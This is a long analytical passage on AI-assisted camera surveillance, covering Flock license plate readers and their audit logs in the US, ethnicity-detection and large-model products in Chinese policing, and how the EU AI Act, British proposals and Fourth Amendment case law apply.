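Langley says Flock assists police in more than one million solved crimes a year. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) gives the same figure as investigations that Flock aided, and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives it as crimes that the scans helped officers investigate. These claims are very different, because a detective may look up a plate and learn nothing, or solve the case through a confession the next day.

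Some individual successes are more convincing. Police used Flock in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Langley says the network detected over 20,000 stolen cars and 1,000 missing people in July 2026. The stolen-car claim would be fairly easy to check by looking at whether officers who responded to alerts recovered the cars.

Flock Safety makes its boldest claim in *The Future of Investigations*, which credits its cameras with "100% homicide solve rates" in Tulsa and in Cobb County, Georgia. Those rates don't show how many of the killings detectives would have solved without the cameras. Finding out would require comparing the results with earlier years and with similar places that had no plate readers. A better test would be to install cameras in randomly chosen districts first and compare those districts with the ones still waiting for cameras.

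The cameras can be useful even if few of their reads flag a crime, because a detective may need only one record out of millions. Critics sometimes overlook this. SlashGear, for example, points out that Oakland's 293 readers made 638 million reads in 2025, hardly any of which flagged a crime. But the low share does mean that police record a lot of innocent travel for each crime they investigate. Even on Flock's own figures, the network makes about 240,000 scans for every crime it helps with.

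Independent evidence may come later from Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina who was still working on a Flock study in August 2026. Rankin and Lauer (2026) interviewed him for *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. Officials already have to decide whether to use Flock without that evidence. Austin ended its Flock contract in June 2025, and in May 2026 its mayor said plate readers could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree sooner.

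### Cancellations and state limits

Rankin and Lauer report that more than 50 agencies or local governments cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026. The count comes from DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras. Even if all these agencies and governments had been police customers, they would be less than 1% of the 7,000 departments that Chatellier counts.

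Opposition crosses party lines. The council of Lago Vista, a Texas town that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to end its Flock contract. Some opponents have destroyed or stolen cameras. In one Minnesota town, every Flock camera disappeared overnight, and the police won't replace them, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*.

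A city that cancels its Flock contract may still use plate readers. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and hired Axon, a competitor, under new rules on how long to keep data and when to share it with federal authorities. Those rules may protect drivers more than the change of supplier does.

Some state laws restrict sharing. California, Illinois and Virginia prohibit immigration searches of the kind logged in Missouri, according to Van Pelt, and Illinois also forbids sharing data on reproductive health care. Virginia limits who may use the cameras, so Henrico County revoked its fire marshals' access in August 2026 after an internal review. States can enforce such laws most easily against their own agencies. Illinois can punish a department that shares its data illegally, but it has little control over an officer in another state who gives a false reason for a search.

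Watford (2026) reports that lawmakers across the political spectrum are seeking new restrictions. Republicans in Congress filed at least two bills in July 2026. Courts are also considering whether police need a warrant to search plate records.

### What Flock changed

On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that it would make several optional safeguards mandatory by the end of the year and change some defaults.

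| Change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Default storage falls from 30 days to seven | Existing customers keep their current period, and any agency can choose a longer one |
| "Evidence Mode" keeps data for active investigations | The ACLU fears that it could preserve everything a search touches |
| Agencies can block outside searches by type of offense | The officer who searches states the offense |
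| Every police search needs a case code | An officer could enter the code of an unrelated case, or bypass the rule by claiming an emergency |
| Software called Audit Assistance flags unusual searches, and Flock locks out some users | Nobody independent has tested how much misuse it catches |

The shorter storage period is probably the most useful change for cities that adopt it. Langley says police run more than 90% of searches without a full plate within a week, so the change would have little effect on most investigations. An officer trying to trace an ex-partner's movements over the past month would find only the last week of data. The ACLU recommends keeping data for only 48 hours.

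### What search logs catch and what they miss

Flock already keeps the kind of search records that French inspectors would need for general video models, so its network gives some idea of how well such records work as a safeguard.

Without the logs, EFF couldn't have counted protest searches or found the slurs. Van Pelt reports in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that an officer in Joplin, Missouri, left the force after citizens noticed suspicious patterns in published logs. The department had missed those patterns for 14 months.

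The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* found that only a few of the dozens of cases it analyzed first came to light through internal investigations. Most emerged after victims reported the officers, which victims who suspected nothing would have had no reason to do.

The number of searches is part of the problem. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers ran 230,000 in two years, and nearly a third gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Reviewing each search for one minute would occupy a full-time employee for the two years, and a minute isn't enough to check whether a reason is true.

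Audit Assistance, which Flock launched in April 2026, reduces that work. It flags patterns such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers, Techlicious reports. Savannah's police found misuse through the tool, and the department fired six employees over it, four of them officers. A sheriff in Georgia also credits the tool with exposing misuse by deputies.

But as the ACLU argues, we can't tell from arrests whether the tool catches 95% of offenders or 5%. An independent tester could find out by having authorized officers run fake personal searches and counting how many the tool flags, much as the French committee wanted staff to stage intrusions.

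Even a perfect audit flags a search only after the officer has learned where the person's car has been. An automatic lockout can prevent repeated searches, but it probably won't prevent the first, because one lookup under a plausible case code resembles ordinary police work. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice argues that a judge should approve searches beforehand. That would prevent more misuse than an audit, though it would slow urgent searches unless the rules made an exception for them.

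Plain-language searches will be harder to audit than plate searches. An officer who looks up one plate 69 times leaves an obvious pattern in the log. If the officer instead describes the person's coat one day and their bicycle the next, the entries may not match. A request for the cars most often seen in a neighborhood doesn't name a target. To judge such searches, a reviewer would need to see the query, its results and what the officer did with them.

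Flock's own searches need checking too. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* reports that an account called Flock Intelligence searched the cameras of Dunwoody, Georgia, 606 times in five months, often looking for political expression. Flock employees may have been testing the filters, but this can't be confirmed from the published log because the user's name and case number are hidden.

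Campaigners disagree about how much of the logs the public should see. In Van Pelt's *Who Watches the Watchers?*, the activist defends publishing them with plate numbers and says this led to charges against a Milwaukee officer. The ACLU and EFF want laws against releasing the plate numbers. Both sides have a point, since a list of plates that police searched for can expose victims and innocent drivers as well as bad officers. Agencies could replace each plate with a random code that stays the same throughout the log. Readers could then see that an officer had searched for one car 69 times without learning whose car it was.

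## Large models in China's city cameras

Much of what the public knows about Flock comes from search logs that American police had to release. Researchers have no comparable logs for China, so they rely on tenders, exposed software and manufacturers' advertisements. These sources are much better evidence of what police wanted to buy than of how well the systems work.

### What the Xinjiang platform treated as suspicious

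Police in Xinjiang, in western China, were combining camera data with other records well before general video models existed. They used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data about people and flags some of them to officials as potential threats. In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a phone app that officers used to communicate with the platform, and researchers took it apart. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that lawful, everyday behavior could make someone suspicious, such as avoiding the front door, rarely talking to neighbors or using too much electricity. Officials sent some of the people the platform flagged to political education camps.

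The platform drew on wifi sniffers, police checkpoints, banking records and home visits as well as cameras, according to SecurityWeek. Officials could enter much of this information themselves, so they didn't need software that could understand a scene. A general video model could take over some of that work by trying to answer questions such as "Who left by the back door?" from footage.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question, which left no room for human review.

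### Alerts for Uyghur faces

Most of the people authorities have detained in Xinjiang are Uyghurs or members of other mainly Muslim groups. In testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, Healy (2021) of the trade analysts IPVM described a draft police standard from 2017 that called for face recognition systems to sort people into "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The Ministry of Public Security never published that draft, but a national standard from the same year called for "ethnicity" and "skin color", without naming any group.

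Manufacturers built what the draft described. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* reports on a confidential Huawei document that lists a "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions of software from the Chinese company Megvii and records that the software "passed" a test of it. According to ID Tech Wire, Huawei replied that this was only a test with no real-world use, and Megvii said its technology wasn't designed to target ethnic groups.

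The evidence about Hikvision, China's biggest video surveillance company, comes closer to showing a sale. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a $6 million contract that Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, awarded in December 2022. The contract specified Hikvision technology with Uyghur detection, which was to label each person "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur". Hikvision had previously claimed that it removed such features in 2018, according to The Register's *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*. The contract shows that a county was still ordering the feature, but it doesn't prove that anyone switched it on, because the contract went to another company and officials may have copied an old specification.

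Demand extended beyond one county. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used about 346,000 government records to examine procurement in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. According to Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, terms in those records include "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The Han are China's majority ethnic group.

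Such an alarm would usually be wrong in a place like Hainan, where few Uyghurs live. If one passer-by in 10,000 is Uyghur and the software classifies 95% of Uyghurs and 95% of everyone else correctly, only about one alert in 500 would concern a Uyghur. More accurate software would flag fewer other people by mistake, but it would still flag Uyghurs.

Police can also combine ethnicity with behavior. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a tender in which police in Hangzhou, in eastern China, called Uyghur university students "people of concern". The police wanted a terrorism risk score for each person and alerts for "abnormal behaviors" such as gathering at religious sites. Chinese identity cards list a person's ethnic group, so police who can match a face to a card don't need software to guess ethnicity from the face.

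### What the manufacturers advertise

Hikvision and its competitor Dahua now sell products built on their own large models. In June 2025 Hikvision launched AcuSeek, a video recorder that it says can find footage within seconds from a typed description (Hikvision, 2025). Hikvision's *How text search works on HikCentral Professional* describes control-room software that can search video, license plate records, door-entry logs, visitor data and alarms together from a single sentence, and that keeps all the footage on the customer's own server.

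Dahua also offers this flexibility for live monitoring. Dahua Technology's *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future* advertises "Text-Defined Alarms", which users create by describing what should trigger them. In 2022, protesters against China's Covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper. If the product works as advertised and doesn't block such requests, police who had it then could have set an alert for blank sheets on the first evening. They could describe an ethnic group the same way, even if the manufacturer had removed "Uyghur" from every menu.

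Most of the evidence that these products work comes from the companies selling them. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, visitors asked a Hikvision camera what kind of scene it was viewing and whether there were safety risks, and its answers appeared on a screen, according to 钛媒体's *海康，被AI改写* (2026). A demonstration like this doesn't measure how often the answers are right.

Hikvision says its large-model cameras cut false perimeter alarms by more than 90% compared with conventional AI, according to the trade site asmag. Without the original false alarm rate, a buyer can't tell how many would remain. The same cut in Hamburg's false alerts would still have left police there with about 113 of them for 11 relevant alerts. Detecting perimeter breaches is also among the easier tasks, as the French trial found with intrusion.

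Other companies claim far more. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports from a police equipment expo in Beijing where firms said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. A tester could check a camera's pulse reading against a heart monitor's, but no instrument exists for checking its assessment of someone's motives.

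### What police have ordered and what they use

The best evidence of recent purchases is Olcott's (2026) *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times article based on a dozen tenders and interviews with people familiar with the contracts. The table combines Olcott's examples with one from Ryan and colleagues and a police statement reported in Zhao's (2026) *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*.

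| Place | Evidence | What it describes | Does this need a general video model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangjiang, Shanghai | 2023 procurement document | Alerts for crowds; detection of illegal parking and street vendors | No |
| Yaodu, Sichuan | Tender | 175 cameras with alerts for abnormal behavior | No |
| Datong | Police tender | Cameras that recognize gender, posture and clothing | No |
| Hangzhou | Industry executives | Police using upgraded equipment that "saves a lot of time" | Unclear |
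| Hong Kong | Police statement | Face recognition across a camera network since November 16, 2026 | No |

Narrow detectors could do everything described in the three orders from mainland China, though some suppliers may be using general models. A Hikvision executive told Olcott that police can now find footage with a text prompt. That is probably true of the product, but it doesn't show how many police forces have it. There is therefore much less public evidence that general video models are used on Chinese city cameras than the advertising suggests.

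Ryan and colleagues report that Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to the city's data platform in February 2025, and that many local police bureaus announced similar steps. These announcements are also easy to misread, because R1 processes only text. It could summarize records or help plan a police response, but other software would first have to turn the video into words.

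One exposed system shows what police hope to do once they have combined their records. In *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026), a security researcher known as NetAskari describes finding an unprotected demonstration platform designed for police in Zhangjiakou, a ski resort city. It contained real data on foreign journalists, including passport photos and phone numbers. It tracked visitors by their train seats and by photos from ski resort ticket gates, and mapped people's relationships by how often cameras had filmed them together. Police could draw these links without a model that understands what two people are doing, but two strangers who take the same bus every morning could then look like associates.

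### AI in courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues studied the use of AI beyond street surveillance, focusing on changes between 2023 and 2025. They drew on case studies, procurement documents, company filings, job postings and state media. They tested models directly for a separate chapter on censorship, but their account of policing, courts and prisons relies on documents, so it is good evidence of what officials planned and announced but weaker evidence of results.

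Ryan and colleagues' main example from policing is the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, which tracks events ranging from emergency calls to waste disposal violations. Western media linked it to at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. Pudong hasn't announced how it uses large language models, and Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI in such systems is "still in relatively early stages".

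AI has a more direct influence on decisions in Shanghai's courts. Prosecutors there use software that recommends whether to prosecute and what the sentence should be. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the software's advice must explain why and get a superior's approval. Because agreeing takes less effort, the rule could push prosecutors to follow recommendations they doubt. Defendants learn the recommendation, but not the data behind it or the software's accuracy figures.

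Chinese prisons already use cameras to assess behavior and emotion. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a face recognition system used at roll call flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, and a psychologist then intervened. Prisoners can't avoid the camera or easily dispute how the system classifies their expressions. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI increases existing threats in Chinese criminal justice rather than creating new kinds.

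### Old cameras and small budgets

Police installed much of the current network in the mid-2010s, and heat and rain have since damaged many of the cameras. Olcott reports that new AI models can cost up to three times as much as older equipment. Some authorities save money by keeping their cameras and replacing only the local servers that collect the video, but a better model can't recover detail that a worn lens didn't capture.

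The budgets are modest too. Yaodu allotted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000), or roughly $760 per camera. The largest tender Olcott reviewed was for about 10 million yuan. If each of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent that much, the total would be 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the estimated 300 billion that authorities spent on the first generation. Some local governments have paid late or not at all. In 2024 Hikvision withdrew from five contracts in Xinjiang, and a person with direct knowledge attributed the withdrawal to payment problems.

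Combining data from different agencies is harder than buying cameras. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analyzed about 76,000 procurement notices and found coordination "partial at best". Olcott still found fragmented software six years later.

*热度褪去！大模型落地安防一年，真实行业现状远超想象* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网, argues that large models haven't transformed the security industry. The models invent details, respond slowly and need too much computing power to run on a camera. Developers have cut them from 32 billion parameters to seven billion and then three billion, and narrow detectors still perform better at routine tasks. Companies mostly use small vision-language models to double-check the detectors' alerts, and larger ones to analyze the data afterwards. The article has no named author and gives no test results, but its account fits the error rates researchers have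 measured elsewhere.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires anyone who installs cameras in public places to do so for public security and to put up signs. They may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. However, state bodies don't need consent to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to notify people if doing so would impede those duties. Since police can describe nearly all their monitoring as public security, the law probably restricts them less than it restricts private businesses such as shopping malls.

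### Do outside accounts exaggerate?

Accounts of these systems may well be exaggerated, because foreign critics and Chinese salespeople often rely on the same brochures and tenders, and both have reasons to take them at face value. Zheng writes that new police systems make the old ways of evading surveillance obsolete, but bases much of this on a demonstration platform with data from around 2021. State media exaggerate as well. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and notes that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025, but it does not compare places with and without the technology.

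Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese surveillance at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the old system was "reactive" and poor at understanding people whom police weren't already watching. A series of violent attacks in public places exposed those limits.

But a system that can't predict a stabbing may still be good at finding people afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that after the 2022 protests, police tracked down and warned even protesters who had covered their faces. The police had phone trackers as well as cameras, so one kind of data could make up for gaps in another.

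Surveillance can also control people without being accurate. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* describes Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who scanned her identity card at a mall checkpoint in Xinjiang in 2019. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. She normally avoided this by pretending to have forgotten her card and acting like a wealthy Han student. Her trick shows the checkpoint was easy to get past, but she still had to plan her trips around it. Exaggerated accounts of surveillance may even help the police by making people more careful.

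### Exports

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, a description that covers the whole industry. The documented government purchases include much older systems. Uganda's police, for example, confirmed to Reuters in 2019 that they had bought a $126 million camera network from Huawei. Hikvision and Dahua advertise their text search to customers abroad, but the advertisements don't show that any foreign police force has bought it or uses it to watch behavior.

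### Who could refuse?

Chinese police face much weaker outside checks on surveillance than exist in France, where a regulator could object to Veesion's software, or in Texas, where a town council could end its contract with Flock. The Communist Party controls China's police, prosecutors and courts. Kondi found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment in the four regions, and a state-owned company holds the controlling share in Hikvision. Hikvision has defended itself by saying that it follows local laws, but official standards called for ethnicity recognition, so following them would not have protected Uyghurs.

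Foreign AI companies could do little to limit surveillance in China by withholding their models. Accounts linked to China have misused American chatbots, but Hikvision and Dahua have their own models, and police can run DeepSeek's on their own computers. Chinese developers do have to make their public models refuse some requests. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard that requires tests with at least 2,000 questions across 31 categories of risk, and the rules behind it forbid content that "subverts state power". The government thus uses refusals to protect itself from the public, whereas a model that refused to pick out Uyghurs or protesters would restrict the government's own surveillance.

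Export controls on chips don't fill the gap either. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found that the chips specified in surveillance tenders for vocational schools in Xinjiang were too weak to fall under the controls on advanced AI chips. Stricter controls would have to cover fairly ordinary hardware, which is easy to resell. Kondi recommends also targeting the distributors and the agencies that use the equipment, since sanctions on named foreign manufacturers have less effect as China's own industry grows. This could make surveillance more expensive for local governments that already struggle to pay for it, but they could still buy from Chinese companies that do no business abroad.

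## What the law forbids in the European Union, Britain and the United States

In the European Union, Britain and the United States, unlike in China, independent courts can order police to stop using a surveillance system. But the strictest rules in all three places cover identifying people or tracing where a known person has been. Software can flag a man for standing in a square too long without using his name or face, and an officer can then walk over and question him.

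### Four bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI outright and lists others as high-risk, which means that suppliers and users must meet duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. Four of the bans could affect camera software:

- Police may not identify people live in public places from biometric data such as their faces. There are exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing terrorist attacks or other serious threats to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes.
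- Nobody may use AI to infer emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or other beliefs, politics, sexuality, or whether they belong to a trade union.
- Nobody may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

Suppose a city's police connect a general video model to the cameras in a square and ask it every minute whether anyone is loitering.

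| Provision | Does it cover the loitering question? | What could bring the system under it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live identification | No, because the model compares nobody with a database | Checking loiterers against a watch list of faces |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and school | No, because a square is neither | Asking which market workers look bored |
| Ban on sorting by sensitive traits | No | Asking for loiterers of one race |
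| Ban on crime prediction | Probably not, because the model reports what someone is doing | Scoring visitors' risk of offending by age and nationality |
| High-risk list: emotion recognition | Arguable | Asking who seems about to steal |
| High-risk list: profiling by police | Arguable | Recording how often each person returns |

The first "arguable" comes from the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which includes inferring people's intentions. A narrow loitering detector only times how long someone stays, but a general model has to assess whether a person standing still has a reason to be there, which comes close to inferring an intention from posture and movement. If a court agreed, a system asked "Is anyone loitering?" would be high-risk under this entry, even though one asked "Has anyone stood here for ten minutes?" would not.

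That argument also works only if posture and movement count as biometric data. Campaigners in France said that a silhouette or a way of walking could count. The AI Act's definition of biometric data gives them a little support because it omits the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) condition that the data must allow someone's unique identification. But the Act's preamble says courts should interpret the two definitions together.

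The other doubtful entry covers software that police use to profile people while detecting or investigating crimes. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including behavior and movements. Flagging someone for lingering seems to fit that definition, but police could argue that an alert only describes what someone is doing at that moment.

Under the Act, anyone who repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. An officer who changes the question put to the system could therefore make the police force responsible for testing and documenting a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

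For now, the force wouldn't have to meet those duties. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the duties for high-risk uses such as policing were due to follow on August 2, 2026. The EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, nine days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used by police, to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

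The Act's general application date remained August 2, 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Two new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, but they cover AI-generated sexual imagery, not surveillance.

### What data protection law adds

EU data protection law already applies to the loitering system. Footage is personal data if someone could reasonably work out who is in it, even if nobody tries. When police run the system, the Law Enforcement Directive requires the processing to have a basis in law and to be necessary for a police task. Shops and most other operators need a lawful ground under the GDPR, and they must assess the risks before monitoring a public area on a large scale.

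Police also may not rely solely on automated processing to make decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law allows it and provides safeguards. An officer who checks each alert before acting would normally satisfy this rule. But if software sends hundreds of alerts a shift, a regulator can't easily tell whether the officer checked each one or just tapped the screen to approve it.

Data protection law also fills a gap in the ban on sorting people. Clothing isn't biometric data, so police could probably ask a model to find women in headscarves without breaking that ban. The results would reveal religious beliefs, though, and police may process such data only when strictly necessary.

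So far, the need for a legal basis has restrained behavior detection more than the AI Act has. Baden-Württemberg had to change its police law before the Mannheim trial, and France's regulator used the GDPR against Veesion's shoplifting-detection software. But a parliament can create that legal basis by passing a law, as France's did for the Olympics.

### Britain's proposed framework

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its police must follow data protection, human rights and equality law, which courts have applied mainly to face recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

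The same reasoning could apply to a general model if any officer can ask it any question. A police force might argue that the court was concerned with biometric data, and that timing how long people stand still is less intrusive.

The British government has proposed new legislation. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from December 4, 2025, to February 12, 2026. According to a minister's statement published in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), the consultation asked whether the framework should cover "biometric, inferential, and object recognition tools". Inferential tools draw conclusions about people's emotions or actions from their bodies and movements. If the government includes them, the law would cover behavior detection even when the software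 identifies no one.

A law can cover a technology without restricting it much. The Home Office told Parliament that it wants police to use face recognition and similar technologies "at significantly greater scale". Its *Options assessment* said the consultation would lead to legislation, and the department promised a response within 12 weeks, or by early May 2026 if counted from the closing date. Until Parliament passes a new law, existing law determines what police may do.

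In its response, the law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wants the framework's scope to depend on a tool's purpose, so that it covers tools that monitor people or infer things about them. JUSTICE would also include local councils and the tax and benefits agencies when they enforce the law. That seems wise, because a law limited to police forces might not have covered the Willesden Green trial, which a transport authority ran and then redirected toward prosecuting fare evaders.

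Page objects in *Two cameras, two rules* that the reform leaves out private operators. A shop and a police force could run the same software on the same street under different rules, and the shop could still pass its alerts to the police.

The legal scholar Asress Gikay proposes a layered system in which Parliament sets general rules and safeguards, and secondary legislation adds detailed rules (Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*). This would let the government respond quickly to new technology, but as with France's list of eight events, ministers could also relax the detailed rules without a new act of Parliament.

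Rules also need someone to enforce them. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner calls for a "meaningful regulatory regime" that puts principles such as necessity into practice (Webster, 2026, *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*).

### Why American law left conduct in public unprotected

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict police actions that don't count as searches. It also binds only the government, so it doesn't stop a shop from analyzing its own footage.

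Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court has asked whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For conduct in public, the answer was usually no, because any passer-by could see it. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. By the same logic, an officer could watch a man loiter all afternoon, in person or on a screen.

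The Supreme Court became less comfortable with this logic once police could track people without following them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained records of a robbery suspect's movements from phone companies. The Court held that getting seven days of such records is a search. It stressed that the records cover nearly everyone, so police can reconstruct the past movements of people they had no reason to watch at the time.

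In 2021 two federal appeals courts applied *Carpenter* to cameras and reached different results. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city for up to 12 hours a day. The company kept the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot and couldn't be identified from the pictures alone, but the Fourth Circuit held that using the pictures was a search, because police could follow a dot to a home and check other records to work out who it was.

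In *United States v. Tuggle*, police pointed three fixed cameras at a suspected drug dealer's home for about 18 months. The cameras showed what happened outside that one house but not where its owner went. The Seventh Circuit held that this wasn't a search, although the judges worried about where such surveillance might lead.

A live loitering alert is more like the surveillance in *Tuggle* because it concerns one place for a few minutes, while searching a month of footage from every city camera for "man in a red jacket" is more like Baltimore's surveillance planes. The same software could do both, so a city's legal risk may depend on how many cameras it connects and how long it keeps the footage.

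### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on location searches

The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police used a warrant to have Google search its records for phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first provided data without names on 19 phones, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

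The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. On June 29, 2026, the Court rejected that argument, partly because police could choose any two hours from a database that covered everything. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Critics of street cameras can cite the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling because under it even a short query in a huge database can be a search. Police can cite it too, because the Court distinguished *Knotts* partly on the ground that the beeper in that case tracked a car only on public roads, whereas phones go into homes and doctors' offices. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* makes this second point and notes that the ruling never mentions plate readers.

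Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had conducted a search, but on the ground that the location records were Chatrie's own property. Gorsuch's reasoning would probably do little to protect people filmed on a street, who don't own the footage of themselves. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that even after *Katz*, the Court had recognized that legislatures were primarily responsible for regulating new investigative technology.

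### Judges disagree about Flock

Most courts that have considered Flock's license plate readers have allowed police to search the records without a warrant, but one of the latest rulings required one.

| Court | What the cameras recorded or police obtained | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Court of Appeals, October 2025 | Pictures of a car on Norfolk's streets | No |
| Federal court in Norfolk, January 2026 | 475 sightings of one plaintiff's car in four months | No |
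| Federal court in California, September 2026 | Four pictures from each of two cities | No |
| Federal court in Oklahoma, October 2026 | Over 50 sightings in a month, in several states | Yes |
| Federal court in Alabama, November 2026 | Records of a suspect's car | No |

The Virginia Court of Appeals reasoned that the system "simply took pictures" of a car on public roads, as quoted in Flock Safety's *Flock Applauds Virginia Court of Appeals Ruling Affirming Constitutionality of LPR Cameras* (2025). In the Norfolk case, two residents sued over the city's whole network of 176 cameras, Courthouse News reports. Judge Mark Davis wrote that plate readers could become too intrusive at some point, but "not today", according to WHRO (2026).

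The Oklahoma case began when a deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. Judge Sara Hill called the Flock camera system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and threw out the evidence. She said that courts may need to reconsider how older rulings apply as surveillance advances, according to Rowe (2026), *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment*. In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis found her reasoning unpersuasive, according to Sanders (2026), *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. Lewis wrote that the cameras provide only snapshots and that a court can't speculate about what Flock might do later.

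Hill considered what the network lets police do to anyone, while Lewis considered what it had recorded about one defendant. The amount of data doesn't explain their disagreement. The Norfolk plaintiff's car appeared about four times a day and the Oklahoma driver's about twice, both far below the 101 location points a day in *Carpenter* or the 720 that Google typically stored.

*Chatrie* supports Hill's approach, since the Court said that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds. This also seems to weaken the California ruling, where the judge relied partly on how few pictures police had obtained. Lewis has a stronger argument when he points out that the cameras photograph cars on public roads.

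These trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, expects an appeal in the California case, which he discusses in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). According to the same article, the Eleventh Circuit heard arguments on plate readers on July 29, 2026. That court's decision would bind federal trial courts in Alabama.

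The Norfolk plaintiffs have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes. The Institute for Justice (2025) argued on their behalf in the trial court that surveillance with large gaps can still be a search, as it was in Baltimore. The privacy group EPIC (2026) adds that police can combine plate records with other data to infer who people are.

Observers disagree about the prospects of legal challenges to Flock cameras. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees recent state and federal cases as evidence that warrantless use of the cameras is unconstitutional. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) gives such challenges "long odds". Most rulings so far have gone against the challengers, but most of the cases haven't reached a federal appeals court since *Chatrie*.

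### Is video analytics itself a search?

In *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a Texas Law Review article, the law professor Andrew Ferguson argues that using video analytics on citywide camera networks should count as a search. He focuses on real-time crime centers, where police watch linked cameras. Chicago's network has more than 32,000 cameras. Ferguson found no federal or state law that regulates video analytics in general, although some places regulate face recognition or plate readers.

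He first argues that the old rulings about public places don't settle the question, because the software identifies each object in the picture by matching it to patterns it has learned. He calls this an active search process rather than a passive observation. Second, he argues that *Jones* (the GPS case) and *Carpenter* require courts to treat using the software as a search, because it lets police follow people and objects across a city and back in time.

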